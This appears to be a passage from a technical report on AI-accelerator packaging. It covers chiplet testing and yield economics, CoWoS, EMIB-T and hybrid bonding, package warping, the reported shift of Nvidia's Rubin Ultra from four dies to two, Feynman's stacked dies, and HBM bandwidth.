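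Some faults arise only when the parts are assembled. Testing a single die may miss a defective bump, one of the tiny solder contacts that join the die to the package (Synopsys' *Production Test of System-in-Package with Die-to-Die PHY IP*). Testing after assembly is also difficult because heat can warp the package so that the probes no longer meet the right contacts (Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Die Assemblies Require More Detailed Test Plan Earlier*). System-level test comes last and runs the product under conditions similar to real use.

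### Why manufacturers do not test everything

The bumps that join dies in advanced packages are small and close together, so probing them requires finer and more expensive probe cards. A manufacturer can add larger pads just for testing, but they take up die space. Chip Scale Review (2021) argues that such solutions only move the cost to another part of the process, and that splitting a die also means repeating the set-up and basic connection tests for every chiplet. Slessor and Leong, who work for the probe-card maker FormFactor, report in *Strategies for Wafer Probe in a Chiplet World* (2022) that relative spending on probe cards has risen since the mid-2010s, partly because more testing now takes place on the wafer.

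Machine time is the other main expense. *CATCH* calculates the cost of a test by multiplying the price of a second on the machine by the number of test patterns, the number of clock cycles needed to load each one, and the length of a cycle. With 20,000 patterns, 10,000 cycles per pattern and 10 nanoseconds per cycle, a test takes two seconds. Catching the last few per cent of faults usually requires many more patterns, so the machine tests fewer dies per hour.

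Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to test dies before assembly. Tadayon of Intel calls well-characterised known good dies critical to the success of chiplets, because the yield of a stack is the product of the yields of its dies. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) considers known good dies too costly for stacks made in high volume. It recommends building test circuits into every layer, so that the manufacturer can check each layer before stacking and know what to repair. FormFactor says that fully testing every memory die before stacking is often uneconomic. All three want some testing before assembly, and how thorough it should be depends on the value of what a bad part would ruin. A faulty memory die caught in a finished stack ruins only that stack, but a faulty stack in an accelerator can also ruin the processor. HBM can make up half the cost of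 an accelerator package, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*.

### Thirty parts in one package

Even perfect dies can be lost during assembly. If each of n parts attaches successfully with probability p, the whole package succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 30 parts, this is 74% if p is 99%, and 97% if p is 99.9%. TSMC plans to produce a package with about that many parts in 2028, combining about ten large compute dies with 20 HBM stacks.

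The individual connections must be far more reliable still. For a part with 100,000 contacts to have a 99.9% chance that all of them work, no more than about one contact in 100 million can fail. Designers make this easier by including spare lanes, which are extra wires that can replace faulty ones. *DT-MATCH* (Tan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also uses test results to decide which dies to put together. Two dies can share a link if their faulty lanes at each position add up to no more than the number of spares. A die that fails this condition with one partner may meet it with another, or after the manufacturer rotates it 180 degrees. Finding the best matches for a stock of dies is NP-hard, so the paper uses approximate methods for large stocks.

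TSMC reports high assembly yields for CoWoS, its family of interposer packages. In May 2026, one of its vice presidents said packages with an interposer 5.5 times the reticle limit had yields above 98%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). In August, another said yields were consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products and reached 99% in some cases, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). If such a package has 12 parts, a 98% yield means each part attaches successfully about 99.8% of the time. At the same rate, packages with 30 parts would have a 95% yield.

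Neither report defines the yield. The figure probably excludes compute dies and memory stacks rejected before assembly, and may also exclude faulty interposers, losses from attaching the assembly to the substrate below, and packages that fail burn-in or system-level test. It may also count packages that work only after repair as good. So even if the yield for CoWoS is 98%, the yield for the whole process from wafer to finished accelerator could be much lower.

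Intel's experience shows that these losses can be serious. Its competing technology, EMIB-T, reportedly yields about 90% (The Tribune's *TSMC unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium*). DIGITIMES (2026) reported in September that Google was considering CoWoS as a backup for a 2027 TPU because yields of the EMIB-T substrate were lagging. A yield figure that covers only die attachment would not include losses from bad substrates.

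### AMD's MI300, Nvidia's B200 and spare cores

All three reasons for using chiplets apply to AMD's MI300 family. Zhang and Shen describe the MI300X as eight compute dies on a 5-nanometre process, stacked on four 6-nanometre dies that hold cache, memory controllers and input-output circuits. Eight HBM stacks sit beside them. The compute dies benefit from the newer node, but much of the circuitry below them would gain little from it. *CATCH*, which uses wafer prices published in 2020, puts 7-nanometre silicon at $0.13 per square millimetre, about half the price of 5-nanometre silicon.

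The design also lets AMD reuse dies in different products. The MI300A has six compute dies instead of eight and adds three dies of ordinary processor cores. The four dies underneath have the same functions in both products. AMD can therefore spread the cost of designing a compute die over both.

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, has two dies, each close to the reticle limit. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each die would yield 45%, the same as a single die of that size in an earlier generation. A working pair takes twice as much silicon as one working die, so the B200 has more area per package but no better yield. A single die of 1,600 square millimetres would yield only 20%, and it would exceed the reticle limit. The B200's silicon is no cheaper than that of two separate accelerators, and its advantage over them is the fast link between its dies.

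All the yields so far assume that one defect ruins a die. AI processors can tolerate some defects, because they consist largely of identical cores and the manufacturer can switch off a few faulty ones. Nvidia's A100, for example, uses 108 of the 128 processor blocks on its die.

Suppose that 100 identical cores take up 80% of an 800-square-millimetre die, and the product needs only 96 of them. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die almost never has more than four defective cores, so in practice only a defect in the remaining 160 square millimetres ruins it. The spare cores therefore raise the die's yield from 45% to 85%, which is higher than the 82% yield of a 200-square-millimetre chiplet without spare cores.

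Chiplets can have spare cores too, but they gain less from them. If each of the four chiplets has one spare core and 10% more area for links, and any defect in that added area is fatal, 93% of the chiplets work. Four working chiplets then take 945 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 939 for one working large die, so splitting no longer saves silicon. This result depends on the assumed numbers, and a new node with many defects would still favour chiplets. But it suggests why Nvidia kept making dies close to the reticle limit long after AMD had begun to split its processors.

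### What the cost models found

In cost models, splitting a large die into a few pieces usually saves money, but each further split helps less. Feng and Ma found that defects accounted for more than half of the manufacturing cost of a single 800-square-millimetre die on a 5-nanometre process. Going from three chiplets to five reduced the cost of defects by less than 10% and increased the overhead. *CATCH* modelled a chip of the same size split into between 4 and 64 chiplets. The cheapest option was nine chiplets of 88 square millimetres each at 3 nanometres, and four of 200 square millimetres each at 40 nanometres.

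*CATCH* favours smaller pieces partly because it assumes 0.5 defects per square centimetre, five times the density in the example above. It counts 70% of the area as vulnerable to defects at 3 nanometres, so the Poisson formula gives a yield of only 6% for a single 800-square-millimetre die. This baseline is so pessimistic that almost any way of dividing the die looks good by comparison.

*ChipletPart* uses the same cost model. One of its test designs cost 24% less as six chiplets than as a single die, but the smallest design was cheapest as a single die. Mixing 7-, 10- and 14-nanometre chiplets lowered costs by 7% on average compared with using 7 nanometres throughout, though the saving was 10% for an AMD server processor and less than 1% for the A100.

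Zhang and Shen give the most detailed results for real accelerators. They estimated the cost of each company's own design, including memory, at a volume of one million packages, then used a program to search for cheaper designs. For the middle column, the program could change how the processor is divided but not the kind of packaging.

| Accelerator | Company's design | Cheapest found with the same kind of packaging | Cheapest found with any packaging |
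|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $2,308 | $1,821 | $1,792 |
| Nvidia H100 | $3,162 | $2,087 | $1,999 |
| Nvidia GB200's GPU | $4,744 | $4,582 | $3,120 |
| AMD MI300X | $3,609 | $3,750 | $3,468 |

AMD's design is already within 4% of the cheapest one found, and the program found no design as cheap using AMD's own packaging methods. By the model's estimate, Nvidia could have made the H100 34% cheaper by splitting its die. For the GB200's GPU (the B200 design), placing more dies side by side would save only 3%, because the processor and memory already fill most of the interposer. Saving 34% would require stacking 16 compute dies, made on an older 6-nanometre process, on top of other dies.

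There are good reasons to doubt that Nvidia could achieve these savings. The yield model, taken from *CATCH*, leaves out redundancy, so it treats a large GPU die as worthless after a single fatal defect. Half of the saving across the seven processors studied comes from lower design costs per package, and this part would shrink at higher volumes. The cheaper designs also send far more data between dies. Link capacity rises from 4 to 80 terabytes per second for the H100 and from 18 to 105 for the GB200's GPU, but Zhang and Shen do not model power or heat. They also assume that a circuit performs equally well on any node allowed for it, which leaves out the energy savings that make new nodes attractive.

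The models are therefore more useful for comparing ways of splitting a chip than for predicting how much an accelerator maker would save. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* estimates yield in a more suitable way, by simulating random faults and checking whether the working parts can still communicate with one another.

### UCIe and chiplets from different firms

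Chiplets would be cheaper to design if companies could buy some of them ready-made, as they buy memory. This requires a common way of connecting them. UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) is an industry standard for links between dies, with versions for ordinary packages, advanced packages with denser wiring, and stacked dies. It specifies how dies exchange signals, so that dies from different designers can in principle communicate. According to *ChipletPart*, links can be up to 25 millimetres long in an ordinary package, while the advanced version guarantees 2 millimetres.

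Following the UCIe standard takes extra chip area because its link circuits are larger than the simplest alternatives. When *ChipletPart* kept one division of an AMD server processor fixed and replaced compact custom links with UCIe, the cost rose by only 1% to 2%. When the program was free to divide the processor again, the larger circuits led it to use fewer chiplets.

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, show how the UCIe standard could reduce packaging costs. They propose an accelerator with 16 identical chiplets, each a memory stack with processing circuits in its base, connected by UCIe links in an ordinary package without an interposer. In their simulations, cutting link bandwidth from 1,024 to 128 gigabytes per second slowed text generation by only 2.4% to 4.2%. They estimate that each package would cost 38.4% less to make than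 an earlier design of the same kind. But the chiplets all share one design, so the proposal does not depend on dies from different firms working together.

Accelerators already combine memory and processor dies from different firms. SK hynix, for example, makes HBM that sits beside Nvidia's processors, but HBM has its own interface and does not need UCIe. In the leading processors, a single company still designs all the logic dies, as AMD did for the MI300X and Nvidia did for the two in the B200. Tan and colleagues see UCIe as a sign of a shift towards an open market in reusable chiplets, but little of that market exists yet.

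Firms that use a common link must also agree on the size, power supply and cooling of each die, and on how to test it. IEEE P3405, a separate standard in preparation, covers part of this by defining how manufacturers number, test and repair the lanes between chiplets. The firms must still agree on who pays when a die from one company ruins a package containing good dies from others.

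## Joining dies side by side and in stacks

Tested dies still need connections fast enough to let them work as one processor. Manufacturers place dies side by side on a layer of wiring, stack them, or do both in the same package. The methods differ mainly in how closely they can space the contacts between dies.

### What a link costs in watts and edge length

A circuit sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. Long wires also weaken and distort the signal, so the circuits at each end use more energy to amplify and correct it. Space also limits the number of wires between neighbouring dies, because the wires have to cross the edges that face each other. The contact pitch, which is the distance from the centre of one contact to the centre of the next, limits how many fit there.

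In the table below, the figures for connections inside a package are the published design targets of UCIe, the industry standard for links between dies. For the two side-by-side versions, they assume 32 billion transfers per second on each wire. Companies' own links can be better or worse. The 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for a circuit board is a round figure for a long electrical link.

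| Connection | Contact pitch (µm) | Bandwidth | Energy per bit (picojoules) | Power to move 10 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 400–1,000 | varies with the link | about 5 | 400 W |
| Ordinary package substrate | 100–130 | up to 224 GB/s per mm of edge | 0.5 | 40 W |
| Interposer or bridge | 25–55 | up to 1,317 GB/s per mm of edge | 0.25 | 20 W |
| Hybrid-bonded stack | 9 | about 4,000 GB/s per mm² of area | 0.05 | 4 W |

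The link between Blackwell's two dies carries 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits, per second. This takes 400 watts at 5 picojoules per bit and 20 watts at 0.25. Because 400 watts is too much of a 1,000-watt accelerator's power to use on one link, dies in separate packages get slower connections in practice. Blackwell's NVLink, at 1.8 terabytes per second, would use 72 watts at 5 picojoules per bit.

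The power needed to link two processor dies through an ordinary substrate, 40 watts, is acceptable, but the dies don't have enough edge for the connections. At 224 gigabytes per second per millimetre, a 10-terabyte-per-second link needs 45 millimetres of edge, and the longest side of a die at the reticle limit is 33 millimetres. An interposer or bridge needs less than 8 millimetres for the same link, which leaves the rest of the edge free for memory. In a stack, where contacts can cover the whole face of the die, the link would need only 2.5 square millimetres.

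### Substrates, interposers and bridges

An ordinary package substrate is a small circuit board, with copper wiring between layers of polymer film. Dies sit face down on the board, connected to it by solder bumps a little over a tenth of a millimetre apart. This design is cheap and works well for server processors whose dies exchange moderate amounts of data.

CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", puts an interposer between the dies and the substrate. In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. In outline, TSMC makes such a package as follows:

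1. It etches deep holes into a silicon wafer without transistors and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals from one side of the interposer to the other. It then prints fine wiring on the surface.
2. It places tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the wafer and joins them to the wiring with tiny solder bumps.
3. It fills the gaps under and around the dies with resin.
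4. It grinds the wafer down from below until the ends of the vias appear, and adds larger bumps there.
5. It cuts the wafer into modules and solders each one to an ordinary substrate.

The wiring is fine because TSMC prints it with the same kind of equipment it uses for chips, so the reticle limit also applies to the interposer. To make a larger one, TSMC has to stitch several exposures together. Beyond about four, production slows considerably and the patterns become hard to align where they meet. Larger interposers also have lower yields, and fewer fit on a wafer. Silicon interposers therefore become impractical at around 3,300 square millimetres.

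CoWoS-L avoids this by using silicon only where dense wiring is needed. Small silicon bridges lie under the edges of neighbouring dies, and a moulded polymer layer with coarser copper wiring surrounds them. Each bridge is small enough to print in one exposure and to yield well. AnandTech's *TSMC Preps 6x Reticle Size Super Carrier Interposer for Extreme SiP Processors* describes CoWoS-L as the technology that enlarges interposers to six times the reticle size, or 5,148 square millimetres.

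Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) drops the interposer, a large and expensive layer, and puts the bridges in the substrate instead. But a plain bridge blocks the power wires coming up from below, so power has to detour around it to reach the part of the die above. EMIB-T, the newest version, has vias that carry power straight through the bridge, as Electronics For You's *Advanced Packaging Scales AI Chiplets* explains. These vias matter most for HBM, which needs both dense wiring and plenty of power at the edge of the stack.

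An Intel test package described by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis combined bumps at pitches of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres. A square millimetre holds about 83 contacts at the coarsest pitch and 770 at the finest, so the designer can use fine bumps over the bridges and cheaper, sturdier ones elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects Google to use EMIB-T in its TPU v9 and considers it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI accelerators. According to Electronics For You, Intel can already build packages of up to eight reticles at its New Mexico plant and plans to exceed twelve by 2028. An eight-reticle package is larger than any TSMC now produces with CoWoS. But reported yields for EMIB-T are well below those for CoWoS, which makes it harder to build such packages in volume.

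### Hybrid bonding

Solder sets a lower limit on pitch because it melts during assembly, and if the bumps are too close together, the solder from one can touch the next and cause a short circuit. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes the faces of two dies until they are almost perfectly flat, with copper pads lying slightly below the surrounding insulator. It presses the faces together so that the insulators stick to each other, then heats the pair. Copper expands more than the insulator, so the pads push against each other and fuse. The surfaces must be extremely clean, because one speck of dust can hold them apart over an area far larger than itself.

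TSMC's version is called SoIC and Intel's is called Foveros Direct. Intel's first generation had a 9-micrometre pitch. TSMC plans a 6-micrometre pitch for dies on N2 in 2028 and a 4.5-micrometre pitch for dies on A14, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. TSMC expects A14-on-A14 stacks to be ready for production in 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of N2-on-N2 stacks. The smaller pitch explains all of that gain, since (6 ÷ 4.5)² is 1.78.

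TSMC also says SoIC has 56 times the connection density of 2015-era CoWoS and five times its energy efficiency. The density figure matches a reduction in pitch from 45 to 6 micrometres. That baseline is ten years old, and the finest bumps in Intel's test package are already about one and a half times as dense as bumps at a 45-micrometre pitch. Hybrid bonding at a 6-micrometre pitch is 36 times as dense as those Intel bumps.

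A manufacturer can bond single dies to a wafer or bond two whole wafers face to face, and 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026) notes that SoIC supports both. Bonding whole wafers is faster, but it joins each die to the one opposite even if either is bad. If 80% of the dies on each wafer were good, only 64% of the pairs would have two good dies. Bonding single dies lets the manufacturer discard the bad ones first, so it suits large processor dies better.

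### From 5.5 reticles to 14

TSMC's roadmaps now feature package size prominently, alongside process nodes. The table converts reticles to area at 858 square millimetres each. The 2016 entry comes from TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS-L*, and the 2020 entry from TSMC's packaging news page. The later entries come mainly from TSMC's April 2026 announcement and from accounts of the same roadmap by TrendForce and by Nenni (2026) in *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*.

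| Year | Size in reticles | Area (mm²) | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.5 | 1,290 | Processor and 4 HBM stacks |
| 2020 | 2 | 1,720 | not stated |
| 2026 (in production) | 5.5 | 4,720 | not stated |
| 2027 (2025 plan) | 9.5 | 8,150 | 12 or more HBM stacks |
| 2028 (planned) | 14 | 12,010 | About 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 (planned) | more than 14 | more than 12,010 | Up to 24 HBM stacks |
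| 2029 (planned) | 40 or more, system-on-wafer | about 34,300 | Up to 64 HBM stacks |

TSMC announced the 9.5-reticle version in 2025. In April 2026 it announced a roadmap that goes straight from 5.5 reticles to 14, so it is unclear whether the 9.5-reticle version will still arrive in 2027. The ten dies and 20 memory stacks planned for 2028 would fit on the 14-reticle version. Ten dies at the reticle limit would cover 8,580 square millimetres, leaving about 170 square millimetres for each memory stack. The schedule looks harder to meet, because interposers grew by a factor of 3.7 in the ten years to 2026 and TSMC now plans a further factor of 2.5 in two years.

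Nenni also reports a projection that a single CoWoS package will hold up to 48 times as many compute transistors in 2029 as in 2024, and have 34 times the memory bandwidth. Growth in package area from 3.3 reticles to 14 would increase the transistor count only 4.2 times. TSMC's stated gains in logic density from N5 to A14 multiply to about 2.3, which brings the total to about ten. The remaining factor of almost five would have to come from stacking compute dies and from devoting more of the package to them. The projection therefore depends on TSMC's customers stacking several layers of logic, which nobody has yet done in a large AI processor. Most of the growth would also come from extra silicon, which the buyer has to pay for.

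### Why large packages warp

Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and an ordinary substrate by about 15. When a package cools by 200°C after soldering, a 100-millimetre length of silicon shrinks by 0.06 millimetres and the same length of substrate by 0.30. The difference, 0.24 millimetres, is almost seven times the finest bump pitch in Intel's test package. Because the two layers are already joined, they cannot slide past each other, and the package bends.

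The bowing gets worse quickly as packages grow, because the height of the bow in an evenly bent sheet increases with the square of its width, and so in proportion to its area. With the same materials and thickness, a 14-reticle package would bow about 2.5 times as much as a 5.5-reticle one. Bumps near the corners can then fail to touch their pads during assembly. Even if they join, repeated heating and cooling in use can crack the bumps or pull the resin away from the dies.

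Engineers can fight warping with stiffer frames, thicker substrates and materials that expand more like silicon, but each remedy has drawbacks. The design of the lid also matters. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* reports a rumour that Nvidia had to change from two heat spreaders to one on the ordinary two-die Rubin because the first design warped too much in volume production.

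### Panels instead of round wafers

TSMC assembles CoWoS modules on round wafers 300 millimetres across, and large rectangles fit badly into a circle. About 60 dies at the reticle limit fit on a wafer and cover 73% of it. The next table gives the corresponding numbers for large packages, ignoring the gaps needed for cutting and the unusable rim.

| Package | 300 mm wafer | 310 × 310 mm panel | 515 × 510 mm panel |
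|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles (68.7 × 68.7 mm) | 10 (67% of area) | 16 (79%) | 49 (88%) |
| 14 reticles (100 × 120 mm) | 3 (51%) | 6 (75%) | 20 (91%) |

TSMC's answer is CoPoS, "chip on panel on substrate", which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. According to 龙 in *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*, early panels measure about 310 by 310 millimetres, and later ones 515 by 510 and 750 by 620. The smallest panel has only 36% more area than a wafer but holds twice as many of the 14-reticle packages in the table. This gain depends on the package's shape, as the smallest panel would hold only four square packages of the same area, 110 millimetres a side.

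Accounts of the design differ. 龙 describes a panel that replaces the silicon interposer. According to *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* (Zafar, 2026), the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo describes a glass layer between polymer layers in the substrate, with no interposer. Glass would also help with warping, since it is stiffer than polymer and manufacturers can choose a kind that expands about as much as silicon.

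According to TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026), Kuo expects volume production in the second half of 2028 and thinks the purpose is to make packages larger than 9.5 reticles economical. Chen (2026) also writes in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* that TSMC is accelerating the technology to relieve cost and capacity bottlenecks. Unlike most of the methods described here, panels could directly lower the cost of packaging a given amount of silicon, but the saving depends on yield. Manufacturers have refined equipment for round wafers over decades, and a large panel that goes wrong ruins more packages at once.

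### Whole wafers

TSMC's system-on-wafer technology makes a package as large as a whole wafer by placing many tested dies on a wiring layer and leaving that layer uncut. SoW-P, a version for logic dies alone, entered mass production in 2024, according to TrendForce. SoW-X, planned for 2029, adds HBM and can hold up to 16 CoWoS modules.

The American company Cerebras has sold wafer-sized processors since 2019, each made as a single piece of silicon rather than assembled from separate dies. TSMC makes them by printing the same pattern of cores across a whole wafer and adding wiring across the strips where it would normally cut. The current processor, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres, equal to almost 54 reticles. A wafer that size always has defects, so Cerebras makes the cores very small, includes spares, and routes data around the faulty ones.

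Because signals stay on the silicon, links between neighbouring cores are extremely short. But every circuit has to use the same process node, and the wafer has no room for HBM. The WSE-3 relies on 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which is far faster than the memory in a Blackwell package but has less than a quarter of its capacity. With SoW-X, each part can come from the process that suits it, and TSMC can reject bad dies before assembly. However, SoW-X also has the problems of other large packages. Its joined parts can warp over a much greater width, and a failure late in assembly can ruin dozens of expensive components.

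### Heat and power in stacks

A stack takes up less area than the same dies side by side, so it has less surface for cooling. Suppose two 800-square-millimetre dies each produce 500 watts. Side by side, they release 0.63 watts per square millimetre. In a stack, the cooler on top has to remove 1.25 watts per square millimetre. Heat from the lower die also has to pass through the upper one, so the lower die runs hotter.

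The usual solution is to stack a hot die with a cool one. AMD and TSMC do this in desktop processors, where the extra layer is cache memory that produces little heat, as heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* explains. AMD's MI300 accelerators do the same, with the compute dies on top, next to the cooler. When both layers consist of compute circuits, both run hot, and heise reports that manufacturers have not yet solved this problem for mass production.

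A designer can also run stacked dies more slowly. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, power falls with the cube of the speed, so two dies at 79% of full speed would produce as much heat as one at full speed and do 1.59 times the work. In practice, leakage and the minimum working voltage limit this gain. Each square millimetre of silicon also does 21% less work than it would at full speed, so stacking is a poor way to lower the cost of computation unless buyers value the energy savings enough.

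Power has to travel up from the circuit board, so a die at the top of a stack receives its current through vias in the die below. Those vias take up space that the lower die could have used for circuits. The currents are very large. At an assumed 0.8 volts, delivering 1,000 watts takes 1,250 amperes, and delivering 2,000 watts takes 2,500. Losses in a wire grow with the square of the current, so doubling the power through the same wiring at the same voltage quadruples the loss. Delivering power is also difficult in packages with dies side by side, which is why Intel put vias through its bridges.

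### Rubin Ultra: from four dies to two

These limits have affected Nvidia's plans for a major product, Rubin Ultra. In March 2025, the company announced an accelerator with four compute dies, each near the reticle limit in size, and 16 stacks of HBM, for release in the second half of 2027. That design would have joined two complete Rubin processors in one package and reached 100 petaFLOP/s in a 4-bit format.

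On 1 April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that manufacturing plans assumed only two dies instead of four. Four dies would have needed a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, 36% to 45% larger than the biggest CoWoS packages in production that year. This would have considerably lowered yield and raised costs. The 9.5-reticle version that TSMC had once scheduled for 2027 would have been large enough.

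On 30 June, SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra because of "manufacturing execution concerns". The replacement has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, so each package offers roughly half the performance originally planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. 龙 cites a more specific explanation from another firm, Global Semi Research, which said that with the four dies arranged two by two, the substrate warped in several directions and the dies did not make full contact with it.

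These reports remain unofficial. Some readers accused SemiAnalysis of bias against Nvidia, while others complained that the news was three months old. The second complaint, if anything, supports the story, since the *Commercial Times* had already reported two dies and given a similar reason. Several accounts now agree on the change, though they may draw on the same supply-chain sources.

Nvidia's public statements did not settle the matter. On 6 July, a representative told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," in response to a different report, about a delay to Kyber, the rack intended for Rubin Ultra. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that Nvidia gave no further details, so the representative could have meant the original roadmap or a revised one. On 15 July, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised "giant amounts"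 of the ordinary Vera Rubin systems but did not address the reported delay, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

According to one rumour, Nvidia will make up for the smaller package by mounting two-die packages in pairs on the board. Mujtaba expects this to preserve the performance Nvidia first announced. It could preserve the number of operations per second if the system contained twice as many packages. But Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, a review of the company's 2026 conference, count 144 Rubin Ultra packages in a Kyber rack, as many as Nvidia had planned with four dies each. With 144 two-die packages, a rack would have 288 compute dies instead of 576. Data would also move more slowly between paired packages than inside one, since Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes per second to and from each package, compared with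 10 between Blackwell's dies.

A forecaster would have to halve the expected performance per package. Performance per dollar might hardly change, since a package with half the silicon and memory should cost much less. But the buyer may pay more for boards, cooling and networking, because the same number of dies needs twice as many packages.

In September, DIGITIMES reported a further reduction, this time in the height of the memory stacks. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, attributes this to the price of memory, so the reduction is not evidence of a packaging problem.

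### Does Rubin HPC have four dies?

On 16 November 2026, Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a processor for scientific simulation due in 2028. It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its general-purpose arithmetic units. In *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, Kampman (2026) infers a four-die layout from that number. If this were right, Nvidia would be returning to the kind of package it had reportedly abandoned in June.

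The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. Rubin has 28,672 CUDA cores on two dies, or 14,336 on each. Three of these dies would have 43,008 cores and four would have 57,344, so a processor built from them would need four to pass 50,000. Nvidia could also design a new die with 25,000 cores, in which case two would be enough. A simulation chip could make room for the extra cores by dropping some of Rubin's circuits for low-precision AI arithmetic.

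Nvidia's published material does not suggest four dies. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) reports that the company speaks only of cores "on a single GPU" and that its picture of the chip does not appear to show several dies. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reports eight sites for HBM stacks, the same number as on the two-die Rubin and half as many as on the original Rubin Ultra. A four-die processor with eight stacks is possible, but each die would have half as much memory bandwidth as a die on the two-die Rubin, given the same type of HBM. That would be an odd choice for simulation, which is often limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

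Nvidia's performance claim does not help establish the layout either. *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) quotes the company as promising three times the performance of Blackwell, without a number format or a named workload. Power consumption would be a useful clue, but *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) notes that it is among the details Nvidia has not disclosed. Until Nvidia publishes the layout, Rubin HPC should not count as evidence that four-die packages have become practical.

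### Stacked dies in Feynman

Nvidia expects to introduce Feynman, the generation after Rubin and Rubin Ultra, in 2028. At the company's conference in March 2026, Huang confirmed that Feynman will stack GPU dies on top of one another. According to heise, Nvidia's roadmap shows Feynman as noticeably smaller than the two preceding accelerators, and the finished product could consume more than 2,000 watts.

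Stacking would avoid the problem that reportedly ended the four-die Rubin Ultra. Four 850-square-millimetre dies take up 3,400 square millimetres side by side but 1,700 in two stacks of two, so the package can be smaller and should warp less. But Nvidia has to cool compute dies beneath other compute dies. It has not explained how it will do this or how it will divide the work between the layers. A lower die that held mostly cache and input-output circuits would be much easier to cool than a second full processor.

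Other details about Feynman come from the supply chain. 凤凰网 reports that it will use TSMC's A16 process, more SoIC stacking and customised HBM. A16's backside power delivery leaves less silicon to spread heat sideways, which makes stacked dies even harder to cool. TSMC has reportedly raised its SoIC target from 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 to 50,000 by the end of 2027, which suggests that it expects considerable demand for stacking. TechNews mentions a rumour that Feynman will also be the first product to use CoPoS. Supply-chain sources cited by 张 expect Feynman in the second half of 2028. Kuo expects CoPoS to enter volume production in the same half-year, so if Feynman depends on it, there will be almost no room for delay.

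## Memory in the package and the cost of moving data

Most of the dies in an AI accelerator's package are memory. A Rubin package has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, each with 12 memory dies on top of a base die. Wccftech puts the memory at 2.5 trillion transistors and the processor at 336 billion. In much AI work, memory bandwidth limits the accelerator's speed, and shrinking the processor's transistors does little to increase that bandwidth.

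### How an HBM stack works

HBM is a kind of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. DRAM needs a different manufacturing process from logic, so large amounts of it have to go on separate dies. The memory maker stacks these dies on a base die and connects them with through-silicon vias like those in an interposer. To fetch data, the processor sends an address across the interposer to the base die, which passes it up to the right memory die. The data then travel down the vias and back across the interposer. Other vias carry power up the stack. According to Siemens (2026), a sixfold increase in vias in the HBM3E generation cut the voltage lost in the stack by 75%.

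A stack's bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each wire, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. In the table below, the bandwidth for HBM2 comes from TechPowerUp, for the next three generations from Embedded Design Blog's *High Bandwidth Memory 4 (HBM4)* (2026), and for the HBM4 standard from Business Wire. The wire speeds follow from the formula.

| Generation | Data wires per stack | Speed per wire (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
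|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 460 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | about 9.6 | about 1,200 |
| HBM4, standard | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |
| HBM4 in Rubin | 2,048 | 9.4 | 2,400 |

Taller stacks hold more data but are no faster. Flaherty reports in *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost* that the HBM4 standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 memory dies of up to 32 gigabits each, for a maximum of 64 gigabytes. Yoon and colleagues point out that a stack of four already delivers the full bandwidth.

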